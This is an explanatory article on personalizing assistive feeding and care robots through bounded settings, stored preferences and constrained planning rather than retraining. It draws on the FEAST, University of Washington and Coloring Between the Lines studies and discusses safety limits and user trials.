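# Personalizing assistive robots through settings, memory and skill selection instead of retraining

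## What stays fixed and what may change in an assistive robot

Assistive robots help people with disabilities do everyday tasks such as eating, washing, dressing and fetching things. Many are single arms mounted on a power wheelchair or table. Others are mobile manipulators, which are arms on wheeled bases that can drive from room to room. Feeding is one of the oldest uses. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues trace it to the 1970s in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, and list two commercial feeders still on sale, the Obi at about $8,600 and the Neater Eater at $6,500. Their research arm at the University of Washington, which has a camera and a force sensor, costs around $50,000. In 2010, 1.8 million Americans needed help with eating because of a disability.

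An assistive robot starts as one design but has to serve people with very different bodies, habits and homes. Engineers can fit it to one person by using that person's data to retrain the neural network that controls it. Or they can leave the tested network alone and change only limited things around it, such as a speed setting, a record of where objects are, or a written note about what the person likes.

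### The people who use them

Much of the variation between users is physical. In *GRACE*, Liu, Ju and colleagues (2025) use a measure called functional range of motion, the set of joint positions a person can physically reach without assistance. A robot that helps with dressing may hold a sleeve opening where one person can reach it but another, after a stroke or a neck injury, cannot. Liu, Ju and colleagues judge that designing a new control program for each user will not scale, and that a single program for everyone will "neither succeed in all cases nor empower individual users".

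People who need help with eating can want very different things from a robot. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025), which describes a feeding system from Cornell University, reports 46 types of request from conversations with 21 people who need this help. One participant wanted the arm to move as fast as possible until just before it reached the head. Another breathes through an opening in the neck and has to eat slowly. Of the two users who helped design the system, one has multiple sclerosis and prefers to lean forward to take a bite. The other has a spinal injury at the neck, can hardly move the head, and needs the robot to put the food inside the mouth.

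Conditions in the room also vary. Jonathan Ko, who is paralyzed from the neck down and worked with the University of Washington team, ate ten meals at home with the team's robotic arm over five days. Ko cannot sit up on consecutive days, so the meals alternated daily between bed and wheelchair, and the tilt of the bed, the height of the plate and the light changed too. A laptop and a mouth-operated joystick obstructed the arm, and Ko sometimes described its path as "threading a needle". In the university's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), Ko adds that a heavy robot might tilt a table and that bad lighting can make face recognition fail. A person's needs also change within a day. Someone with spasticity, an involuntary tightening of the muscles, may tolerate brisk washing after morning medication but need slower, lighter contact by evening.

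These same facts make an unexpected movement dangerous. Someone who cannot lean toward a fork usually cannot lean away from it, and may not be able to push the arm aside. Stopping the robot through its controls can also be difficult. Two of the six people in the Washington team's campus study controlled the system by voice or mouth joystick, and neither method works while the user is chewing or talking. Voice control can also fail in a noisy room. The team therefore mounted an emergency stop button within each user's reach, but it helps only those who can press it in time. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a home user, Henry Evans, who cannot speak and has difficulty chewing and swallowing, and suggests that robots for such users may need an alarm to call a caregiver.

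These users must rely largely on predicting what the robot will do. A person who knows how the arm will approach can decide beforehand whether to let it start. For example, when the light at home made face detection unreliable, Ko did not want the arm "nearing my eyes" by itself and steered it manually. Ko could not have made that judgment if the robot's behavior had changed unexpectedly. Participants in the *FEAST* interviews likewise said that they wanted to understand the robot, especially if its behavior could change.

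### Policy, weights and personal information

In robotics a policy is a rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. The base policy is the tested program, usually a neural network, that does this in the same way for every user. The network contains a large collection of learned numbers, its weights. Training sets them by showing the network examples and shifting the numbers, step after step, so that its output comes closer to the movements in the examples. Fine-tuning is more of the same on new data, here data from one user or home. Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, write each step as

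θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, L measures how far the network's output is from what the trainer wants, ∇L gives the direction in which that error grows fastest, and α sets the size of the step. A single step can move every weight a little. An engineer who compares the numbers before and after will not see from them which movements have changed, and has to run the robot to find out.

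Validation consists mainly of running the robot to check that it behaves acceptably over a stated range of conditions before anyone uses it. The results apply only to that range. If a feeding arm passes its tests with a seated user and a plate at table height, those tests don't establish that it will behave acceptably with a reclining user and a plate on a bed tray.

Personal information can now enter the picture as a separate quantity:

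a ~ π_θ(a | o, m)

Here o is the observation (the current camera images, forces and joint positions), and m is whatever the robot has stored about this user and this home. The policy π, with weights θ, assigns probabilities to possible actions given o and m, and the robot draws its action a from them. Christie and colleagues use nearly the same expression, though their method also changes weights. Retraining changes θ, whereas bounded adaptation changes only m, which must stay inside an allowed set M that the developer fixes in advance.

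Five kinds of m recur in current systems:

- Speed is a typical setting. When *FEAST* picks up food, its speed may be low, medium or high, and the software rejects any other value.
- The robot can remember that the user's mug stands beside the kettle. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CarryOn*, a system for household help, keep a record of objects by place, and the robot has to correct it on finding the remembered spot empty.
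- A caregiver might demonstrate one gentle washing stroke along a forearm, and the robot might store the recording. Ye, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Diff*, find the stored recording that best matches the present scene and use it to steer a diffusion policy, a network that produces a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in steps.
- A taught motion that brings a cup to the mouth has a goal, the point where the cup stops, and a user can move that point without teaching the motion again. The plainest case is a driving skill that Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, write as navigate_to(p), where p is a point in space.
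- A preference note may consist of one word, "vegetarian". With that on file, *CarryOn* responds to the request "Serve me food" by looking for a carrot.

The five act on the robot at different places. A speed setting adjusts a routine directly. The word "vegetarian" goes to a language model, which plans the task and sends a different instruction to the network that moves the arm. The washing stroke goes into the movement network as an extra input. The deeper into a network m goes, the harder it is to predict what a new value will do.

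### Frozen weights do not fix behavior

A robot can behave differently than it did in its tests even if its network has not changed since. In the formula, the action depends on θ, o and m together, so a new m can produce a new movement while every weight stays the same.

Rewording an instruction can greatly change how often a robot succeeds, even when its model is not retrained. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) studied vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. In simulation, one VLA with frozen weights turned on a stove in 100% of trials when the instruction was "switch on the stove" and in 2% when it was "switch on the hot plate". In another task, writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 percentage points. Some of the smaller differences they list may be luck, because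 they compared hundreds of phrase pairs without correcting for the number of comparisons, but a gap of 98 points over 50 trials per phrase is too large to be luck. They also discarded cases in which the less successful phrase could have referred to a different object in the scene.

Stored demonstrations can extend a frozen policy's abilities as well as disturb them. In *Retrieve, Don't Retrain*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated pusher to turn a T-shaped block to two target angles, then tested it on seven others. Its success rate on the new angles was 6.0% without stored examples and rose to 34.9% as the researchers added recordings of a differently shaped pusher, with no further training. This is useful for personalization but also complicates it, because the robot now makes movements that nobody saw when the network was tested.

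A new m can also have no effect when the user expects one. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that some VLAs continued with the old task after the instruction had changed. When told to pick up the tomato sauce, one model picked up the butter, as it had in training. A user who had just corrected such a robot would have good reason to think the correction had worked.

So validation has to cover the range of m as well as the range of situations, and how hard that is depends on what M contains. *FEAST* gives its food-pickup routine three settings: one of three speeds, whether to ask for confirmation, and a waiting time between 5 and 100. If the wait is counted in whole units, there are 3 × 2 × 96 = 576 combinations. Testers don't need to try them all, because a wait of 41 should differ very little from a wait of 40, though how many trials even a small M requires is a statistical question. Checking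 each setting separately is not enough, because high speed may be acceptable when the robot asks before each bite but unacceptable when it doesn't.

Free text is harder to test than waiting times. A vocabulary of a thousand words allows 10³⁰ ten-word notes, and although most are nonsense, the useful ones are still far too many to try. The shortcut that works for waiting times fails here because, as the stove result shows, the robot can perform well with one phrase and badly with another that means the same to a person. Photographs and recorded movements raise the same difficulty. Notes also add a second network, the language model that interprets them. If the supplier updates that model, the same note may lead to a different plan even though θ and m are unchanged, so the tested version of the language model has to stay fixed too.

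One remedy is to accept free text from the user but let only a small M reach the robot. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) give the example of a user who says "that scared me, it's too fast!" Their software turns such remarks into explicit rules, such as keeping the speed low whenever the robot approaches the user, and each rule has to end in a value from a fixed list. The language model can still misunderstand the remark, but it can then only select the wrong permitted value. Even a permitted speed that is safe for most people may be too fast for a user who has to eat slowly, which is a reason to narrow M for each user.

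Freezing a network does not make it safe, because any faults it has remain. Wang and colleagues tested a vision-language-action (VLA) model that had been fine-tuned on 19,664 safe demonstrations, and it still broke safety constraints in 52.6% of 900 test episodes. Some systems therefore put a safety filter between the network and the motors, a separate check that blocks or alters a movement before the robot executes it.

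### What each strategy offers

*Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) describes the dilemma: "An over-constrained robot cannot adapt; an under-constrained robot can be dangerous."

The case for bounded adaptation is that its changes are small and visible. Software can check a proposed value against M before the robot moves. A caregiver can see that the approach speed changed from medium to low, and can change it back. When a user of *CarryOn* withdraws a preference, the system replaces or deletes only that entry. An engineer can also undo retraining by restoring a saved copy of the old weights, but this discards everything the network has learned since. Retraining also produces a new network for each user, so earlier test results no longer automatically apply.

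The argument for retraining is that developers can write settings only for needs they have foreseen. A developer has to realize that speed matters before offering a choice of three speeds, and the people whose needs are hardest to foresee are often missing from the data developers use. Wu and colleagues observe that those who most need robotic help are the least represented in existing datasets. Liu and colleagues collected their measurements from 11 people aged 20 to 30 who wore resistance bands to imitate limited mobility. A base policy built on such data may misjudge an actual user in ways that no setting corrects. Training on that user's own movements could in principle correct these errors without anyone having identified them first. Retraining requires someone to record demonstrations, and it also takes computing time, which Park and colleagues put at roughly 24 hours on one graphics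 processor for each new task with a recent large model.

The Washington system let users choose the positions the arm moves through. Over ten meals, Ko found a use for this that the designers had not anticipated. From one resting position, turning a single joint carried the fork straight to the mouth, so one button press was enough when face detection failed. Settings alone had given the robot a new ability. But Ko also likes ramen, which is difficult for a robot that spears its food, and changing the resting position does not help it pick up noodles.

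## FEAST: changing a feeding robot's settings in plain language

Ko changed the arm's resting position through a menu the Washington team had designed in advance. FEAST, the Cornell system, also has a fixed set of settings, but its users request changes by typing or speaking an ordinary sentence. A language model identifies which settings the sentence refers to, and conventional software then accepts or rejects the new values.

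### Skills built as behavior trees

FEAST is a single arm that switches between three tools: a motorized fork, a handle that fits around a mug with a straw, and a soft cloth for wiping the mouth. Its skills include picking up a tool, putting it back, picking up a bite of food and bringing a tool to the mouth. If the user asks for a drink while the arm is holding the fork, a planning program orders the necessary skills so that the arm puts the fork away, picks up the mug and then brings the straw to the mouth.

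Each skill is a behavior tree, a program laid out as a branching diagram of small steps. The steps at the ends of the branches perform actions, such as moving the arm, or check conditions, such as whether the user's mouth is open. Each one returns success or failure, and the branch points use the results to select the next step. An engineer can read the diagram and see what the robot may do at every point. Nanavati and colleagues also built the Washington arm's movements as behavior trees, partly because the trees are readable.

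Jenamani and colleagues attach settings to the steps. Picking up a bite, for example, has settings for speed, waiting time and confirmation. Other settings control how far from the mouth a tool stops, how deep the fork dips food into sauce, and which signal indicates that the user has finished a sip. Every step and setting has a readable name and description, which the language model uses to match requests to steps and settings.

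FEAST's base policy is a collection of skills designed by engineers rather than one network. The engineers adapted the food-handling skills from an earlier system called FLAIR, and pretrained networks locate the food and the user's head. A user's request doesn't retrain any of these components. Because engineers designed the skills, they know what each setting does, but they would not know this about an extra input to a VLA. FEAST's results are therefore weaker evidence about personalizing a robot that runs on one large network.

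### One request, step by step

An occupational therapist testing FEAST asked it to bring the mouth wipe to 3 cm from the face. The software sent this request to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, along with a description of the situation, the behavior trees and the format of the expected answer. The model has to return a structured update that names the setting to change and its new value.

Software then checks that the answer has the right form and that the steps and settings it names exist. It sends any error back to the model for another attempt, up to three times. Once the answer passes, the software checks that the value is within the permitted range. The therapist's 3 cm was outside that range, so the software rejected it and left the behavior tree unchanged. The language model then wrote a short summary for the screen, explaining that 3 cm was outside the safety limits.

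The therapist asked how close the wipe could come, was told 15 cm, and requested "as close as possible", which the software accepted. In the home study, a similar request had set the distance for all three tools, including the wipe, to 0.07, presumably 7 cm. Either the limit for the wipe changed between the two tests or one of the messages was wrong. The language model also writes the answers to users' questions, and Jenamani and colleagues warn that it can make things up.

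One request can produce several updates, some of which may fail. When a user asked the robot to skip its confirmation screens, the software removed them for picking up a bite, drinks and wipes. It could not remove the one that appears before the fork moves to the mouth, because the model had supplied an invalid setting. A user who did not read the summary would have expected all four screens to disappear.

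Users can also add steps to a behavior tree, but only a pause, a wait for a gesture, or a retraction of the arm, so no added step can move the arm toward the face. The arm stays still during a pause or a wait, and the software allows a retraction only from arm positions that the developers have tested. Aimee Whitneck, the co-designer with multiple sclerosis, had the arm retract after every bite at one meal so that it would not be in the way of a companion who sat across from the robot.

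Jenamani and colleagues write that they chose the ranges to guarantee safety. A range check only confirms that a value is within the range, and someone still has to set the limits. At Whitneck's first home meal, the tools could stop no closer than 7 cm from the mouth. Whitneck needed them closer, so an experimenter lowered the limit to 6 cm. In the notation of the previous section, that changed M, the set of permitted values, and not just m.

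### Gestures that users define

FEAST also lets users invent head gestures to control the robot, which are much harder to describe as settings. The user names the gesture, describes it in a few words, and records three to five examples of it and three to five of other movements. GPT-4o then writes a short Python program that detects the gesture from the tracked positions of the head and face. If the program contains any adjustable numbers, such as how far the head must turn, the software tries ten values for each and keeps those that classify the recordings best. If the program crashes or gets a recording wrong, GPT-4o can try again up to three times, and the software keeps the best version.

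The result is new code that no developer has tested, and a list of permitted values cannot cover it. The program runs in a separate workspace and only reports whether it has detected the gesture, so it does not steer the arm. But a detection can start a movement toward the mouth, so a false one could be unsafe.

Benjamin Howe, the co-designer with a spinal injury, needed such a gesture for eating in company, because talking would have triggered the standard open-mouth signal. Howe's version required the mouth to stay open for five seconds. The interface showed the gesture's accuracy as 83.33%, which with so few recordings can only mean five out of six were classified correctly. Users can try a new gesture with the robot's arm in front of their face and holding no tool, which is probably a better test than the percentage.

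In a separate experiment, three people without disabilities wore restraint bands and performed eight gestures. Detectors with values set for each person had an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.63 for detectors without them. F1 scores range from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed gestures and false alarms. The results appear to come from the same recordings that the software used to build the detectors, so accuracy on new movements may be lower.

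### Protections that do not depend on the settings

Some of FEAST's safeguards apply whatever settings the user has chosen. Before a meal, experimenters mark out where the plate, the drink and the user's head should be. If the camera detects a face elsewhere, such as a caregiver's behind the user, the robot goes into a safe state. The software also detects collisions by comparing the forces in the arm's joints with the expected forces. When the robot places food inside the mouth, it switches to a controller that lets the user push the arm away with little force. The fork holder has a weak point that breaks under excessive force, leaving only the fork tip in the mouth. Both the user and an experimenter have emergency stop buttons, and a separate program keeps checking that the buttons and sensors work.

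The Washington arm aborts a movement when the force reaches a set limit: 1 newton (about the weight of a small apple) when approaching the face, 50 newtons when pushing a fork into food, and 4 newtons otherwise. It also stops if its monitoring program sends no all-clear signal for half a second.

None of this prevents every failure. FEAST's arm fell while switching controllers during one of Howe's meals, and the team had to abandon another of his meals after a similar fall. They suspected a voltage drop.

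### What 21 people asked for

The FEAST team based its settings on interviews with Whitneck, Howe and 19 other people who need help with eating. The 19 were between 20 and 62 years old and had conditions including cerebral palsy, muscular dystrophy and spinal cord injury. In video calls, the researchers showed participants clips of the robot succeeding and failing with different users, then asked what each of them would need. The researchers sorted the answers into 46 types of request. By their count, FEAST can meet 36 of these, the Washington system 17 and FLAIR 15.

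The comparison favors FEAST because its developers used the list to design the system and then did the scoring themselves. At least one entry looks wrong, since they mark the Washington system as unable to detect that the user has finished a bite but write beside that entry that all three systems can. The Washington arm has an optional detector that detects when the fork is empty. Many of the 36 are pieces of equipment, such as a drinking tool, a status light or a detachable fork tip, rather than changes that a user makes by asking.

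The ten requests that FEAST cannot meet are a rough measure of what bounded adaptation gives up:

| What users wanted | What FEAST would need |
|---|---|
| Wipe the mouth of someone who keeps still | A new skill |
| Pick up finger food | A new skill |
| Notice food left on the mouth | A new detector |
| Move in a way that feels natural in company | A definition of such movement, then new motions |
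| Keep the meal warm | A heater |
| Control by eye gaze | Eye tracking |
| Personal button patterns, such as three quick presses | Code written from examples, as for gestures |
| Learn preferences over time | A memory of past requests |
| Change fixed arm positions | A setting, in place of an experimenter |
| Switch between saved scenes | Stored settings, in place of an experimenter |

Retraining might help with the first four items on this list. It would not help with warming the food, and the last four need only more memory or a larger set of permitted changes. The Washington system already offers the last two. So most of these gaps have little to do with FEAST's networks being frozen. However, the interviews could not reveal needs that people discover only after living with a robot for months.

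### The Washington menu

Users of the Washington robot can change three arm positions: above the plate, at rest, and in front of the face before the final approach. They can also set how far from the mouth the fork stops, how fast it moves there, whether the robot continues by itself or waits for a button press, and whether they are in a wheelchair or in bed. Every option is shown on the screen, so users don't depend on a language model to interpret their requests correctly.

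The menu also lets users try a change before eating. During the home trial, Ko would adjust a position, send the arm to it and back, and check whether the camera still found his face. FEAST, by contrast, mostly describes changes in words. Ko called the level of customization "the sweet spot". He did not want to edit the software's model of the surroundings, saying, "Just the thought of it makes my head hurt."

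In six of Ko's ten meals, the robot brought at least 80% of bites to the mouth without manual steering, and in five it picked up at least 80% by itself. Earlier research found that an 80% success rate at picking up food is enough for practical use. An occupational therapist judged that Ko went from depending on a caregiver at meals to needing only someone on standby. But the fork still approached at eye level, whatever Ko changed. One of Ko's caregivers also said that they have to feed him themselves when he is in a rush, because there is no time to set up the robot.

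The Washington arm also had a component that could learn during use which of seven ways of picking up food worked best. For their campus study, the team switched it off to make the robot more reliable and used one fixed movement instead. When that movement kept failing on one participant's strawberries, the participant asked for another, and the researchers restarted the software with a vertical stab, which met the need without any learning.

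*Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026) describes similar communication problems with VoicePilot, which let 11 older adults control an Obi feeder by speech through a language model. Ambiguous commands sometimes made the feeder do things its users had not intended. Kashyap and colleagues also note that no system yet combines individual customization with use in social settings across diverse users.

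### Six meals at home

In January 2025 Whitneck and Howe each ate three meals with FEAST at home: one while concentrating on the food, one in front of the television and one with other people. Across the five meals with solid food (the sixth was a protein shake), the robot's average success rate was 89% for picking up bites and 93% for delivering them. Its lowest pickup rate was for Howe's meal of chicken nuggets and apple slices, where it succeeded on 29 of 37 attempts.

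Experimenters intervened 18 times. Eight interventions concerned the web interface, mostly because of a network fault, and seven concerned hardware, including four caused by a damaged marker on the mug handle. The experimenters classed two others as skill problems and one as a personalization problem. This slightly understates the problems with personalization, because they counted lowering the 7 cm limit as a skill problem. They also answered 20 questions from users, several about how to word a request.

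On a standard workload questionnaire, where 100 is the heaviest load, Whitneck's meals averaged 22 and Howe's 7, against 37 in comparable studies. Both felt more in control of their meals with the robot than with their caregivers. But they had worked with the team since 2022 and are co-authors of the paper, so a new user would probably find the system harder to use.

Whitneck's workload was highest at the meal she ate with other people. She had asked the robot to wait 100 seconds before continuing by itself, but she kept watching the countdown while trying to follow the conversation, and said she would set it "much longer" next time. If this timer has the same range as the one for picking up a bite, 100 seconds is already the maximum. Jenamani and colleagues give no safety reason for a 100-second limit, and a longer wait would only keep the arm still.

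The occupational therapist had not helped to develop FEAST. After reading the categories of request from the interviews, the therapist invented ten situations, such as a user who cannot open their mouth wide or one who wants to finish quickly, and adapted the robot to each. This took 13 requests for changes, two questions to the robot and two interventions by experimenters. The therapist preferred the personalized version in all ten situations and gave the results 5 out of 5. These results are encouraging for the interface, but the therapist was imagining the users' needs and based the situations on categories that the developers already knew.

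### Permitted changes that were still wrong

By default, FEAST treats a nod as the signal that a user has finished drinking. When Whitneck leaned forward to reach the straw, the software mistook this for a nod, and the robot took the drink away too soon. So she asked to use a button "when taking a sip". The language model also applied the button to the fork and the wipe. All of these changes were permitted, so the software accepted them.

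The summary listed all three tools, so Whitneck could see the mistake. She asked about the default way of finishing and then about the alternatives, and learned that the button was now the default and that she could instead use a sensor or a time limit. Her next request, to use the sensor for bites, switched all three tools to the sensor. Asking for the button "only when taking a sip" switched all three back to the button. A fourth attempt got the fork right but not the other tools. On the fifth, she specified the method for each tool, sensors for the fork and the button for sips and wipes, and the robot did what she wanted.

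Whitneck had learned the software's terms by asking about the settings, so she could make a request that left little to interpret. An experimenter also explained how to phrase requests about buttons and sensors. With a menu that had one row for each tool, she could have made the same change in a few taps.

Summaries do not always reveal such errors. The therapist wanted the robot to bring each bite without waiting for an open mouth, but the language model twice took this as a request to remove a confirmation page. According to both summaries, feeding would now continue automatically, which sounded like success. The therapist discovered the problem by asking whether an open mouth was still necessary, and a more explicit request then worked. In another case, the system received Howe's request as "Top show continue confirmation pages", probably a mishearing of "stop", and turned the pages on.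 Shankar and colleagues found that translating remarks directly into rigid rules often misses what the user meant.

Whitneck wanted more ranch dressing on her potato wedges than on her chicken, but FEAST has a single dipping depth for all foods. Even if the language model interpreted her request perfectly, none of the changes it was permitted to make would carry it out. She would have had to adjust the depth between bites throughout the meal.

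Howe ran into the same limit. He asked for more ketchup on his chicken, and later for none on his apple slices. According to the second summary, apples would now get only a light dip. Because one dip depth applied to every food, that change would also have reduced the ketchup on the chicken, but the summary didn't include this. The apples were getting ketchup because Howe had been selecting it on the screen by accident.

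A separate dipping depth for each food would meet both requests, but it would add more combinations to test and require the robot to tell the foods apart. FEAST's detector often confused items on a mixed plate, and during the home meals it needed descriptions as specific as "yellow potato wedge piece" to find the potatoes.

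## Coloring Between the Lines: learning preferences inside a planner's safety constraints

FEAST changes a setting only when the user asks and does not learn from past meals. Another method from the same Cornell laboratory, Coloring Between the Lines (CBTL), uses feedback from each meal to adjust the next. Silver and colleagues built it on planning software whose safety rules are written by hand by engineers. Feedback affects only which permitted plan the robot chooses.

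### Many plans pass the safety rules

When the user requests a bite, CBTL sets up a constraint satisfaction problem. It has variables, each with a range of possible values, and constraints, which a combination of values either meets or fails. A solution gives every variable a value and meets every constraint. For a bite of food, the variables include:

- where the plate stands on the table and which way it faces
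- where the fork hovers above the plate
- the posture of the arm at that moment, as seven joint angles
- the dip: ketchup, barbecue sauce or none
- the ready signal: an open mouth, a button press, or no signal, in which case the robot continues by itself

The plate's position is a variable because the robot can move both the plate and the drink by their handles. One fixed constraint keeps the plate from colliding with the drink. Others require the fork to be above the plate, at a point the arm can reach. The software starts with a rough candidate and repeatedly changes a few values at random until the combination meets every constraint. A motion program then carries out the solution.

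There are usually many solutions. For example, the plate could be a little further left, and no safety constraint covers the choice between ketchup and barbecue sauce. Silver and colleagues call this freedom the null space, a robotics term for the movements an arm can make while its hand stays still. A robot that has no information about its user takes the first solution it finds. CBTL adds personal constraints, learns their content, and looks for a solution that also meets them.

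If F stands for the engineers' fixed constraints, P for the personal ones and S for the set of solutions, then

S(F ∪ P) ⊆ S(F)

because an extra condition can remove solutions but cannot add any. A robot that has learned something false about its user will choose badly among the permitted plans, but it will not choose a forbidden one.

Personalization changes how often the robot uses each plan. Without it, the robot might put the plate near the edge of the table once in a hundred meals. If the user likes the plate there, a personalized robot will put it there at every meal, and a mistake in the fixed constraints that matters only near the edge becomes a daily problem.

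### A view threshold and a taste in sauces

One personal constraint limits how much the arm may block the user's view. It relies on an occlusion score that Belkhale, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer*, developed for planning the fork's path to the mouth. In simulation, their software casts a grid of rays outward from the mouth and records where they hit the robot, the fork or the food. A hit at distance z from the face, and offset x from the line straight out of the mouth, costs

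1 − exp(−α xᵀΣx / z²)

where α and Σ control how steeply the cost rises in each direction. The cost is highest for objects close to the face and far off the line. It rises faster above the line than below it, since objects there are nearer to the person's field of view. The score is the sum of these costs divided by the number of rays.

CBTL sometimes asks the user whether the arm is blocking their view and stores the yes or no with the arm's posture. The constraint permits a posture q if f(q) ≤ t, where f is the occlusion score and t is this user's threshold. CBTL calculates how probable each value of t is from the answers so far, and when it serves a meal it uses the value that best fits those answers.

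A threshold still applies when the furniture changes, whereas a memorized plate position that the user liked would be useless at a smaller table. The threshold also carries over to other tasks, such as serving a drink, because the software attaches the constraint to every arm posture it plans.

A number can't capture a user's taste in sauces, so CBTL stores it as text. The robot sometimes asks which dip the user would like with the food on the plate. The software sends all the foods and answers to a language model, GPT-4o mini, which writes a summary of the user's taste. To plan the next bite, the software gives the model this summary, the food on the plate and one possible dip, and asks whether the user would enjoy that pairing. The summary is a kind of preference note, written by the model rather than the user.

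The software also needs to know how sure the model is. Silver and colleagues found that when they asked for true or false, the model was almost certain of its answer even when it was wrong. They asked for a rating from 0 to 10 instead and calculated

probability of enjoying it = Σ (i/10) pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the rating i. A rating of 8 then means that the user would say yes eight times out of ten. They offer this as a trick that helped in their experiments, and it may not match how often real users would agree.

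### Trying things out on the user

A robot that always serves what it thinks best may never find out that the user would prefer something else. When CBTL has permission to explore, it stops requiring that the personal constraints hold and looks for the plan that would teach it most:

maximize (1/|P|) Σ H(c(v)) over the personal constraints c in P,
subject to c(v) = true for every fixed constraint c in F

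Here v is a plan and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the probability that the user will accept the plan is p, then H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 0 when the robot is sure of the answer and highest, at 1 bit, when p is one half. The robot cannot accept a collision to gain information, because the fixed constraints are conditions the plan must meet and not terms in the sum.

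Suppose the plate can go in three positions, and it would hit the mug in the left one. Suppose also that every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the user answers any questions.

| Plate position | Clears the mug | Occlusion score | Entropy before any answers | Entropy after two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | No | 0.35 | 0.93 bits | 0.86 bits |
| Center | Yes | 0.60 | 0.97 bits | 0 |
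| Right | Yes | 0.25 | 0.81 bits | 0 |

The robot first tries the center, where the entropy is highest, and the user says that the arm is in the way, so the threshold must be below 0.60. Next the robot tries the right, and the user can see well, so the threshold is at least 0.25. The right is now the only position that meets both the collision constraint and the learned one, and the robot serves the meal there. Only a trial on the left could narrow the threshold's range further, because its value of 0.35 lies between 0.25 and 0.60, but the robot never tries it because the plate would hit the mug.

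At the start, the robot chose the center even though it estimated a 60% chance of blocking the user's view. When it explores, the robot deliberately risks violating the personal constraints. That is acceptable for a blocked view or an unwanted sauce, but not for a peanut allergy that the software has stored as a dip preference. Once the robot knew about the allergy, it would have little to learn from offering peanut sauce, but no condition would forbid the robot from offering it. Any limit that protects the user from injury therefore has to be in F, even if it applies to only one person.

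Trying out different pressures on the user's skin is also a bad idea. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) considers a bathing robot whose arm may touch the stomach and the shoulder at once, where easing off in one place can increase the force in the other. When the user complains, the arm retreats to a safe position. The software then tests changes in a simulated copy of the scene and resumes contact only when it has found one that works in simulation.

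### Tests in simulation, on the web and at a table

Silver and colleagues first tested CBTL on simulated users in three environments, with ten random seeds (separate runs with different random choices) for each method:

- In Cooking, the robot heats two ingredients for a user who likes only certain amounts and temperatures.
- In Cleaning, it dusts a room for someone who wants it to touch only two of seven surfaces.
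- In Books, it chooses among nine books and hands one to a user in bed who has particular tastes and a limited reach.

In all three, CBTL satisfied the users better and learned faster than four alternatives. One never learned, one always acted on its best guess, one tried any permitted plan, and one switched at random between the previous two approaches. In Books, the robot that always acted on its best guess stuck with the first book and handover position that pleased the user.

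All the methods used the same hand-written constraints, so the comparison tests CBTL's way of choosing informative actions. None of them retrained a network. The simulated users also suited CBTL. In Cooking, their hidden preferences were upper and lower limits, which is the form of constraint CBTL fits there.

In the web study, 60 participants looked at five meals in different settings, such as fries eaten alone or vegetables with a friend. For each meal, they compared CBTL's choices with those of a version that never learned, without being told which was which. They then gave their ideal dip and ready signal, said whether they wanted the robot to speak, and judged from rendered images whether the arm would block their view. Participants preferred CBTL's choices at every meal after the first (p < 0.005). Their tastes varied widely, with 29 different sequences of dip choices.

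This is good evidence that a few answers are enough to improve the robot's choices, but the other version was easy to beat because it ignored everything participants had said. The fries, potato wedges and tater tots all came with ketchup and barbecue sauce, and both vegetable meals came with ranch and hummus. A robot that repeated a person's last choice from the same pair might have predicted the dips nearly as well. Only 13 participants had ever been fed as adults, and no robot arm moved toward any participant.

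One participant completed the first four meals online, then ate the fifth with a real robot. Without further feedback, the robot moved the plate to keep the participant's view clear. When the experimenters added a drink, which the earlier meals had not included, the robot moved both the plate and the drink. The demonstration shows that a threshold learned from pictures can guide a real arm in a new task, but one participant is too few to estimate how often this works.

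Preferences also change. In another Cooking experiment, Silver and colleagues shifted the user's limits by up to 10% every 3,000 steps. A robot that kept all its old data got steadily worse, while one that discarded its data at each shift recovered quickly. But the second robot received a signal when the preferences changed, which a real user would have to provide. *Dancing Between The Lines* (Raval, 2026) extends CBTL with a statistical model that separates lasting preferences from the effects of a single session. Such a model might suit someone whose spasticity is worse in the evening, though Raval's 16-person case study was about collaboration in shared workspaces.

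### Hazards missing from the constraints

Learning is guaranteed not to make the robot unsafe only if the fixed constraints are correct and complete. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that developers have to write the software that generates the constraints and have no systematic method for designing it.

The Washington feeding robot is an example of the safety constraints engineers specify. Nanavati and colleagues surround the user and wheelchair with a protective shape that the arm may not enter, put virtual walls around the workspace, and map personal equipment as obstacles. Their software also rejects plans that turn the arm's joints too far. These rules are all geometric, and they fail if the camera gets the position of something wrong.

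Some hazards, such as allergies, can't be detected from geometry. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) give the examples of serving peanuts to someone who is allergic to them and handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. They argue that nobody can list all such hazards in advance. A feeding robot has a much narrower job than the household robots they discuss, so a list of its hazards could be far more complete. Someone would still have to add each user's allergies and swallowing problems.

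Even with a list of safety rules, it can be hard to tell which ones apply to a scene. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a learned model 93 rules and 150 combinations of task and scene that it had not seen before. The model found 37.5% of the rules that human annotators considered applicable, and selected exactly the right set in 4 of the 150 cases. It had trained on only 50 scenes, and an engineer who knows the task would probably do much better. A larger model that inspected finished plans correctly passed or failed them in 97.7% of 390 cases, which suggests that spotting a bad plan is easier than listing the relevant rules beforehand.

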